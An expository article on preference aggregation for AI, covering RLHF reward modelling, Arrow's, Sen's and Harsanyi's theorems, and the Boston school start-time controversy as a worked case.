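# Preference Aggregation and Mechanism Design for AI That Represents a Whole Population

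## What has to be settled before an AI can act for a whole population?

Preference aggregation means combining what many people want into a single ranking or decision. Two related fields in economics study it. Social choice theory covers the procedures for combining preferences, such as voting rules and formulas that add up welfare. Mechanism design covers how people behave once they know which procedure will process their answers. Researchers now apply both to artificial intelligence, because a system that acts for many people has to follow some combination of their preferences, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

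In 2017, for example, Boston's school district ran a contest to redesign its bus routes and start times, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won with an optimisation program. The district wanted later starts for teenagers, a more equal spread of the good time slots across racial groups, and lower costs. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes the result. The new timetable would have changed the hours of 84 percent of schools. About 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Previously, 39 percent of white students had started in that slot, and no other group had a larger share. But some younger children would have moved from a 9:30 start to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, civil-rights groups joined wealthier parents in opposing the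 plan, and the district dropped it. In a letter to parents quoted in CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*, the superintendent conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended."

The MIT program was a conventional optimiser, not a chatbot. But it produced one timetable for everyone, so a family that hated the new hours could not keep the old ones while its neighbours switched.

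An assistant with a single user has an easier job than one that acts for a whole population. Two of the Boston program's builders went on to help design an interactive tool that San Francisco used to change the hours of all 133 of its schools in 2021, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). One of the two also worked on a language-model version. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) built agents that help one person at a time search 59,049 possible timetables for ten schools with three possible start times each. Another language model played the user, who might be a parent, a principal or a transport coordinator. Each simulated user had a private utility function, which scored every timetable by how good it was for that user. The users ended up with their own best timetable in 65 percent of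 conversations, against 17 percent when they had only a single exchange. The hard part was therefore finding out what one person wanted. If a parent and a coordinator in the same district both used the method, each might get an ideal timetable that the other couldn't accept, and the method has no way to choose between the two.

### Four decisions that are easy to run together

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask who gives feedback to an AI system, what form the feedback takes, how developers combine it, and how the judgments people express relate to what they really prefer. Boston had to answer much the same questions.

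Somebody had to decide whose preferences count. The district reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but no formula for combining their answers can settle whether those were the right people to include.

Somebody also had to decide what to measure. The consultations had not made clear to families how their own hours would change. Some parents had perhaps accepted earlier elementary starts in principle, then objected when they saw a 7:15 start time. A survey about principles would have recorded different preferences from these parents than a survey about timetables.

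Someone also has to decide how to combine people's preferences. Ellen Goodman, the law professor who wrote the account in The Regulatory Review, notes that the team could have rerun the program with more weight on keeping hours stable, but that this would have made the result less equitable. Setting that weight means deciding whose losses matter most, and the optimiser can't run without it.

The last matter to settle is whether people will report honestly. If a district gives extra weight to families who report hardship, families have a reason to exaggerate it. Better measurement does not remove the incentive, because the incentive comes from how families expect the district to use their answers.

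### Profiles, rules and reports

The *alternatives* are the options to choose between. In Boston they were timetables, and for a language model they are usually the possible responses to a prompt. A *preference profile* lists everyone's preferences over the alternatives. *Ordinal* preferences only rank the alternatives. *Cardinal* preferences also include how much better one alternative is than another, and are usually written as a utility function. If a parent facing a shift of ten minutes and a parent facing a shift of more than two hours both prefer the old timetable, their ordinal preferences are identical.

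An *aggregation rule* takes a profile and returns a group ranking, a choice, or a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each alternative. Lotteries are natural for language models, which already draw each response at random from a probability distribution. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question.

The choice of rule can matter as much as the preferences do. Conitzer and colleagues give this profile of 23 voters and three alternatives:

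| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda rule orders alternatives by how often a voter prefers them to a randomly drawn rival. C scores 54 percent, B 52 and A 43, so the ranking is C, B, A. Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11, giving A, B, C. Ranked pairs compares alternatives two at a time by majority vote. The majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the rule discards the narrowest, A's win over B, which leaves B, C, A. Three reasonable rules therefore put three different alternatives first, even though the votes were honest and correctly counted.

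Social choice theory compares rules for combining people's preferences by their properties. Its impossibility theorems, starting with Kenneth Arrow's in 1951, show that no rule can have certain attractive combinations of properties. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that decisions about how to combine preferences recur throughout AI development, from collecting data to choosing a training objective, and that developers usually make them implicitly or leave out the people affected.

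The comparison of rules above assumed that everyone reports their true ranking, and mechanism design drops that assumption. Suppose the Borda rule is in force and two of the nine voters who rank B first see that C is about to win. They report B, A, C instead of their true ranking, B, C, A. C's score falls to 50 percent, B's stays at 52 percent, and B wins. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that maps what people report to an outcome, and sometimes to payments. It is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. The Borda rule is not strategyproof, because these two voters got a result they preferred by lying.

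### How a language model learns from comparisons

The standard way for language model developers to collect preferences and act on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train agents in video games and simulated robotics. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as *labelers*, the people whose judgments of responses are used in training. A labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking gave one comparison for every pair of responses, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

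To get from comparisons to scores, developers need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. Write $u(y)$ for the utility of response $y$. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\eta\,[u(y)-u(y')]\right)}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the utility difference. The probability is one half when two responses are equally good, and it rises towards one as the difference grows. The *choice sharpness* $\eta$ measures how reliably comparisons follow utility differences. If the utilities differ by 1, people pick the better response 73 percent of the time when $\eta = 1$ and 98 percent of the time when $\eta = 4$. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess ratings, where a difference in Elo points predicts how often one player beats another.

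The *reward model* is a neural network that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Developers adjust it until the formula, with scores in place of utilities, makes the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences". The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and the raw score is not an absolute utility. Because the formula depends only on the product of $\eta$ and the utility difference, the comparisons also can't distinguish a small difference that people judge sharply from a large one that they judge carelessly. In practice developers set $\eta$ to 1 and let the learned scores absorb it.

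The last stage trains the language model itself. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each response to a prompt, and the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before preference training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

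The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy: KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores too hard will find responses that score well for bad reasons. The number $\beta$ is the *optimisation strength*. (Many papers, Ouyang and colleagues among them, write β for the size of the penalty, which is the inverse.) If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to

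$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\beta\, r(x,y)\right),$$

so a response gains or loses probability according to its score, and $\beta$ sets how steeply.

One variant, Direct Preference Optimization, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Another, Constitutional AI, has a model judge responses against a written list of principles. People may still disagree about the principles, and somebody has to weigh them when they conflict.

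### Disagreement as noise and disagreement as conflict

The standard pipeline learns one score for each response, regardless of who is judging. If two labelers disagree about which of two responses is better, the scores can agree with at most one of them, and the formula treats the other's answer as random error. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying view that labelers are interchangeable and their conflicting answers are noisy readings of one shared truth. Christiano and colleagues added more noise by assuming a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. These assumptions seem sensible when people are judging which clip shows a simulated robot closer to doing a backflip.

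*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement when judging text, even between labelers who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Two quite different populations could produce that number. Suppose, for simplicity, that all pairs of responses are alike. If everyone shares the same preference and picks the better response 84 percent of the time, two labelers will agree on 73 percent of pairs. If nobody ever makes a mistake, but 84 percent of people want one response and 16 percent want the other, two labelers drawn at random will also agree 73 percent of the time. The reward model learns the same score gap in both cases, about 1.66.

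How a developer should handle that gap depends on whether it reflects error or conflict. If the 16 percent is error, the model should give everyone the majority's response, and the people who chose the other one will be glad. If it is conflict, the same policy overrules 16 percent of the population every time. More labels would measure the 84 percent more precisely, but they would help distinguish error from conflict only if the developer asked the same people more than once.

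Some of the disagreement is surely error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other 65 to 80 percent of the time, depending on how hard the comparison was, and about 95 percent of the time after discussing the comparisons. Colleagues who talk tend to converge, but a jump that large suggests that much of the original disagreement came from misreading or haste. The same study found that taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. That is an improvement if the researchers were right about what makes a good summary, but if the outvoted labeler wanted something else from a summary, the vote discarded that preference. Ouyang and colleagues had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled by only one contractor each to save money, so such disagreements could rarely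 show up. They acknowledge that where labelers disagree, training towards the average preference may be the wrong aim, and that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

The post-mortems on Boston disagree in the same way. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole if they had understood what the program was optimising for. Goodman allows that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, however well it was explained. Ito's view implies that the district needed to explain the timetable better. But if Goodman's worry is right, explanation would only have made the conflict clearer, and the district still needed a defensible way to decide who would lose.

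A fault in the aggregation rule may do more harm the more power the system has to carry out the rule. If a weak system has a faulty rule, some people get answers they dislike but can ignore. A very capable system could impose the same fault on everyone its decisions affect.

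## Can many people's rankings be combined into one consistent ranking?

A developer can remove some faults from an aggregation rule by choosing a better rule. Other faults turn up in every rule that converts people's rankings into a group ranking. The oldest known example, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, needs only three voters. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), they rank three alternatives like this:

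| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose the group votes on the alternatives two at a time. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by two to one. A consistent ranking would then put A above C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by two to one.

Each voter's ranking is coherent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. This profile has no *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of its three members would both prefer the same other one.

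### Two alternatives are easy

Cycles need at least three alternatives. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that meets three conditions. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) restates them. *Anonymity* requires the rule to treat all voters alike, and *neutrality* requires it to treat the alternatives alike. *Positive responsiveness* means that a voter's switch to X never makes X do worse, and breaks any tie in X's favor.

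Under anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, neutrality requires a tie, because swapping the names of the two alternatives would leave the count unchanged. Positive responsiveness then implies that if one side gains a voter, it must win, and it must still win if it gains more.

So the case for majority rule is strong when a group faces a single yes-or-no question. Labelers in RLHF usually compare responses in pairs, and May's theorem applies to each pair taken alone. Problems arise when a developer combines the pairs into one ranking of many responses.

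### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example only discredits pairwise majority voting. Kenneth Arrow, who was still a graduate student when he did this work, asked whether any other rule does better. Instead of testing rules one at a time, he wrote down conditions and asked which rules meet them all. People submit rankings, possibly with ties, and the rule has to satisfy the following:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile.
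- *Group ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that it compares every pair. Transitive means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if everyone ranks X and Y the same way in two profiles, the group also ranks X and Y the same way in both.
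- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group shares in every profile, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem states that with three or more alternatives and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting violates only group ordering, and the Borda rule violates only independence.

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) proves the theorem by looking for an "extremely pivotal voter", someone who can move an alternative from the bottom of the group ranking to the top by changing only their own vote. The proof shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator.

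1. *If every voter puts B either first or last, the group must also put B first or last.* Suppose instead that the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Let every voter move C above A. B sits at one end of each ranking, so voters can do this without changing how they rank B against A or against C. By independence, the group still has A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, and transitivity puts A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so unanimity requires the opposite.

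2. *One voter is pivotal.* Start with everyone ranking B last, so that by unanimity the group does too. Then go through the voters one at a time and move B from last to first. By the end, B is first for everyone and so first for the group. Step 1 keeps B out of the middle along the way, so it must jump from last to first when one particular voter moves it. Call that voter P.

3. *P decides between A and C.* Let P rank A above B and B above C. Voters who came before P keep B first, voters who come after P keep B last, and all of them may rank A and C as they like. Everyone now ranks A against B just as they did right before P's move, when the group had B last, so the group prefers A to B. Everyone ranks B against C just as they did right after P's move, when the group had B first, so the group prefers B to C. By transitivity it prefers A to C. P is the only voter whose ranking of A and C the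 argument fixed, so by independence the group prefers A to C whenever P does. The same goes for any other pair that doesn't include B.

4. *P also decides the pairs that include B.* Repeat steps 2 and 3 with C in B's place, and they produce a voter who decides between A and B. P's move in step 2 reversed the group's ranking of A and B while everyone else stood still. If the voter who decides between A and B were anyone but P, that could not have happened. The same argument covers the other pairs with B, so P is a dictator.

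### What each way out costs

Dropping unanimity or non-dictatorship helps little. If we drop unanimity, a fixed ranking that ignores everybody satisfies the remaining four conditions, and if we drop non-dictatorship, copying one person's ranking does. The other three conditions are better candidates for dropping.

**Restricting preferences.** Majority voting works well when everyone judges the alternatives along one line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa Bear wants it as hot as possible, Mama Bear wants it as cold as possible, and Baby Bear likes warm best, then hot, then cold. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the alternatives can be placed in one common order, here by temperature, so that each bear has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie to either side of it. Mama and Baby vote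 for warm over hot, and Papa and Baby vote for warm over cold, so warm beats both alternatives.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting always gives a consistent ranking if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The top-ranked alternative is the favourite of the median voter, the person whose favourite is in the middle when all the voters' favourites are put in order. Suppose people are voting on how hot to serve porridge. The median voter and everyone who likes it hotter will vote for the median voter's favourite over any colder alternative, and together they are a majority. Hotter alternatives lose for the same reason.

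Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's profile is not single-peaked under any ordering of the alternatives. If preferences over three alternatives are single-peaked, the middle alternative is nobody's last choice, but in Condorcet's profile each alternative is somebody's last choice.

Whether this helps depends on what people are choosing between. Boston parents may well have had single-peaked preferences about the start time of one school. But the district had to choose a timetable for all its schools at once, and timetables don't have a single natural order the way start times do. Chatbot responses don't either, because they differ in length, tone, accuracy and political slant, and people can care about all four. There is some evidence that deliberation brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked, but labelers who submit comparisons separately don't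 deliberate.

**Weakening independence.** One good reason to require independence is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio. Another 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Kasich first, Kasich would have won, even though no voter would have changed their preference between Kasich and Trump.

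Maskin argues that independence is stronger than this purpose requires and discards evidence about how much people care. Suppose 45 percent of voters rank X, Z, Y and 55 percent rank Y, X, Z. X has a Borda score of 72.5 percent and Y has 55 percent, so X wins. If the 45 percent had ranked X, Y, Z instead, X would still have 72.5 percent, but Y would have 77.5 percent and would win. This violates independence, because no voter's ranking of X against Y changed. But in the first case, 45 percent of voters placed Z between X and Y, which suggests that they prefer X to Y by a wider margin than in the second. Maskin proves that this inference holds on average if an observer has no advance reason to expect one alternative to differ from another.

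He therefore proposes a modified condition, under which the group's ranking of X and Y may depend only on how each person ranks the two and how many alternatives each person places between them. Among continuous rules with an unrestricted domain, only the Borda rule satisfies this condition together with anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and a mild consistency requirement. Consistency requires that if separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative must also come first when the groups merge.

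Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters by adding a condition that small changes in voters' preferences should not matter too much. The exact conditions matter when there are three candidates. For that case, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules that satisfy modified independence and other sensible criteria but are far from the Borda rule.

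Maskin's own example also shows a weakness of the Borda rule. Both groups of voters rank Z immediately below X, as they would if Z were a slightly worse copy of X. If it is, the 45 percent who put Z between X and Y have revealed nothing about how strongly they prefer X to Y. Yet adding Z makes X the winner, when Y would otherwise beat X by 55 percent to 45. Maskin doesn't count Z as a spoiler, because his definition requires that some voters rank it first. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-identical alternatives may be quite common among chatbot responses, and that the Borda rule handles them badly.

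In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) propose another way to weaken independence. Together with five other axioms, it singles out a method called Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest win in every majority cycle. On the 23-voter profile from the previous section, Split Cycle elects B, as ranked pairs does, whereas Borda elects C. Split Cycle and Borda are each the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms, so a developer still has to decide which weakening of independence is right.

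**Giving up transitivity.** A weaker requirement is that only the group's strict preferences must be transitive, while ties need not be. Some rules then satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that all of them are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group strictly prefers X to Y whenever every member of a particular set of people does, and any member who strictly prefers Y can veto that result. If the rule treats everyone equally, the oligarchy includes everyone, so everyone has a veto. Under such a rule in Boston, one family that preferred the old hours could have blocked any finding that a new timetable was better.

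A group could also accept cycles and vote on the options two at a time, but whoever sets the order can then choose the result. In Condorcet's example, C wins if A faces B first and the winner faces C, while A wins if B faces C first and the winner faces A.

**Allowing lotteries.** Arrow's theorem applies to rules that return one definite ranking. In a *random dictatorship*, a draw gives everyone the same chance of being picked, and the group adopts the chosen person's ranking. No one is a dictator before the draw. The resulting ranking is always consistent, and it respects unanimity. The probability that X ends up above Y equals the share of people who prefer X to Y, regardless of what anyone thinks of a third option Z.

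Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study random dictatorship for AI systems. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, with different weights for different people. Under that assumption, a single model can match random dictatorship's average effect on everyone's welfare, so a developer wouldn't have to pick a person at random before each decision.

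Random dictatorship can only select an option that somebody ranks first, so it can miss a good compromise. Suppose half of a population ranks A, C, B and the other half ranks B, C, A. Random dictatorship never selects C, even if everybody thinks C is almost as good as their favourite. It also gives an extreme option a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected if one person in a thousand ranks it first. People might tolerate that in answers to a controversial question, where the next user gets a new draw, but it is hard to defend for a single irreversible decision. Some other lottery rules, such as maximal lotteries, at least choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

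### Private matters

A system that decides for everyone will sometimes decide things that people regard as their own business. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that respecting even a little of this privacy can conflict with unanimity. He showed that no rule can satisfy three conditions at once. The rule must work for every preference profile. It must never choose an alternative if everyone prefers a particular other one. And it must give at least two people a private sphere each, meaning at least one pair of alternatives between which that person's own preference decides.

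Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude disapproves of the book but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort more. The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it belongs to Prude, who prefers nobody, so this rules out "Prude reads it". The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it belongs to Lewd, who prefers to read it, so this rules out "nobody reads it". That leaves "Lewd reads it", but both would rather Prude read it, so unanimity rules this out too.

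Weakening independence doesn't avoid this problem, because Sen's theorem doesn't assume independence. The Borda rule gives "Prude reads it" a score of 75 percent, "nobody reads it" 50 percent and "Lewd reads it" 25 percent, so Prude would have to read the book despite preferring not to.

One response is to let Lewd read the book, even though both people would prefer a different outcome. Another is to ignore each person's preferences about what the other reads, which removes the conflict. But an AI developer would then have to decide, for a very large number of subjects, which preferences are meddling and which are legitimate concern for others.

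### What this does and doesn't rule out for AI

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies both theorems to RLHF and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", a stronger claim than either theorem supports.

The Borda rule, instant runoff and ranked pairs all treat voters equally, and each breaks one of Arrow's other conditions. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't exclude equal treatment. It isn't about uniqueness either, so it doesn't support Mishra's inference that there is no unique voting rule for training a model while treating all labelers equally. Exactly one rule satisfies Maskin's slightly modified list of conditions.

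Mishra's illustration has a different problem. Mishra uses it to show a plurality rule and a majority rule picking different outputs, but it has no majority winner, because no output beats both of the others. In the illustration, 30 percent of labelers rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first places, and output 1 wins an instant runoff. In pairwise votes, output 1 beats output 2 with 55 percent, output 2 beats output 3 with 75 percent, and output 3 beats output 1 with 70 percent, which makes the profile a Condorcet cycle.

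Mishra also adapts Sen's example to a chatbot. The three possible outputs are that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. Labeler A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". Labeler B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets A decide between "complicated" and "fascist", and B between "not fascist" and "complicated". These rankings produce no paradox, because the chatbot can choose "not fascist", which respects both of these decisions, and there is no other output that both labelers prefer. Sen's theorem guarantees a conflict for some sets of rankings, but Mishra treats it as if it guaranteed one for all of them, and even claims that any agent trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

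Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose which voting rule they use still holds despite these objections, because different rules can turn the same preferences into different models. He also recommends building models for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody. That could work for a chatbot, but not for Boston's bus timetable, which everyone has to share.

Arrow proved that every rule of this kind fails for some profiles, but how often that happens is an empirical question. People were reading too much into the theorem long before there were language models. The political scientist William Riker, for example, took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Political scientists have found majority cycles to be fairly rare in real elections. That may not hold for AI, where the alternatives are more numerous and vary in more ways than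 candidates on a ballot.

Arrow's theorem can help identify the flaws a reward model must have. Suppose a developer fits one to labelers' comparisons of every pair in a fixed set of responses. The model gives each response one score, so its ranking is always complete and transitive, and no single labeler controls it. If it has to handle any pattern of preferences, it must therefore sometimes violate unanimity or independence. Conitzer and colleagues similarly conclude that, with rules that use only rankings, a developer can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by letting people's opinions of third alternatives affect how the group ranks two others. They add that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick only a winner, so the problem remains even though a chatbot needs just one response and not a full ranking.

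A developer could also ask people for grades, which can carry more information than rankings. Suppose an odd number of people grade every alternative as good, acceptable or terrible, and the group orders the alternatives by their median grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in 2012 that his theorem did not cover grading. But the grades have to mean much the same thing to everyone. If one person's "acceptable" may be another's "terrible", grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

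## Can strengths of preference be compared and added?

Cardinal utilities measure preferences more finely than grades, but they need a shared scale too. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that they aren't enough by themselves to avoid Arrow's result. The rule must also be able to compare one person's numbers with another's.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show why. Like Celsius and Fahrenheit, utility scales have an arbitrary zero and unit, so we can multiply one person's utilities by any positive number, or add any constant, without changing what they express. Suppose the group is ranking X against Y. Independence allows the rule to use only people's utilities for those two alternatives. If P gives 7 to X and 3 to Y, a change of scale can turn these into any other pair of numbers with X higher, such as 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 2. The only information left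 is that P prefers X, so the rule can use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

### What a rule can compare

Sen therefore asked which comparisons between people would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists three kinds. The first compares levels, such as whether P is better off under the old timetable than Q is under the new one. The second compares differences, such as whether P would gain more from a switch than Q would lose. The third compares each person's position with a zero line, a fixed point such as the poverty line. Each kind of comparison stays the same under some changes to the numbers but not others. A rule must give the same result before and after any change that preserves the information.

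| What a rule can compare between people | Changes that must not affect the result | A rule that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate change of scale for each person | Only dictatorship |
| Levels | One order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Maximin: maximise the lowest utility |
| Differences | A common multiplier, plus a separate constant for each person | Utilitarian: maximise the sum |
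| Which side of zero people are on | Separate order-preserving changes that keep zero in place | Head count: minimise the number of people below zero |
| Levels, differences and zero | A common multiplier only | Prioritarian: maximise a sum in which gains to worse-off people count for more |

With any one of the three kinds, a rule can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Maximin doesn't need cardinal utilities, since it only has to identify who is worst off.

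### Harsanyi's argument for adding

That a group could add utilities doesn't show that it should. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for adding, based on how people and groups should choose between gambles. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem, it concerns a fixed population and lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. It has three premises:

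1. *Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.* The ranking is complete and transitive. If one lottery is better than another, adding the same chance of a third to both doesn't reverse the order. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
2. *The group's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory too.*
3. *The group respects unanimity about lotteries.* If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for somebody, it is better for the group. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto condition, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

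The conclusion is that there are positive weights $w_i$ for which the group's utility is

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x).$$

The utilities $u_i$ come from the first premise. A parent's favourite timetable gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If the parent is indifferent between a third timetable and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the favourite and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the third timetable has a utility of 0.7.

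Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the two-person case with little more than coin tosses. Put P's and Q's utilities on scales from 0 to 1. Give the group a scale on which 0 means that both get their worst outcome and 1 means that both get their best. Write $(p, q)$ for an outcome that P values at $p$ and Q at $q$, and compare two bets on a fair coin:

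- Heads brings $(p, q)$ and tails brings $(0, 0)$.
- Heads brings $(p, 0)$ and tails brings $(0, q)$.

In both bets, P has an even chance of $p$ and otherwise gets 0, and Q has an even chance of $q$ and otherwise gets 0. Both people are indifferent between the bets, so the group must be indifferent too. Since the group values a bet at its average utility, it follows that

$$U(p,q) = U(p,0) + U(0,q).$$

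If Q gets 0 for certain, only P has anything at stake, so the group must share P's ranking. P considers $p$ for certain and a probability $p$ of getting 1 equally good, so $U(p,0) = p \cdot U(1,0)$. Similarly, $U(0,q) = q \cdot U(0,1)$. If we write $w_P$ for $U(1,0)$ and $w_Q$ for $U(0,1)$, the group's utility is $w_P\,p + w_Q\,q$.

The proof assumes that any outcome for P can occur alongside any outcome for Q, which would not be true of two families on the same bus route. The theorem still holds without this assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit.

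The theorem rules out many ways of combining utilities. Suppose a group scores each outcome by its lowest utility, then averages those scores over the chances. It prefers a certain 0.4 for each of two people to a coin toss between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, because one person always ends up with 0 after the toss. But each person expects 0.5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A group that multiplies utilities also chooses the certain outcome, which scores 0.16, over the toss, which scores 0.

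The theorem doesn't fix the weights. $w_P$ is the group's utility when P gets the best outcome and Q the worst, and the premises require only that it be positive. A group with $w_P = 0.99$ and $w_Q = 0.01$ satisfies all of them. For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal treatment by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if levels are comparable between people. Harsanyi thought that a group that accepts his premises must act as if it had compared people's utilities, whether or not such comparisons have any factual basis.

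Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums when aligning an AI system with many people, and they leave the choice of weights to others. The theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that it does not extend to uncertainty, where people may have different beliefs about what will happen.

### Do gambles measure welfare?

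Sen's main objection was that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people rank gambles, and nothing in the theorem shows that they also measure well-being. Suppose that well-being has its own scale, and that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total as one person with 10 and another with 0, so a utilitarian is indifferent between the two outcomes. But Harsanyi's sum of utilities is about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one. The sum is therefore prioritarian, because it gives priority to the worse off.

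Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen on this, but they think the theorem still links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, the group should be neutral about inequality, and if people should be cautious, the group should correspondingly favour equality.

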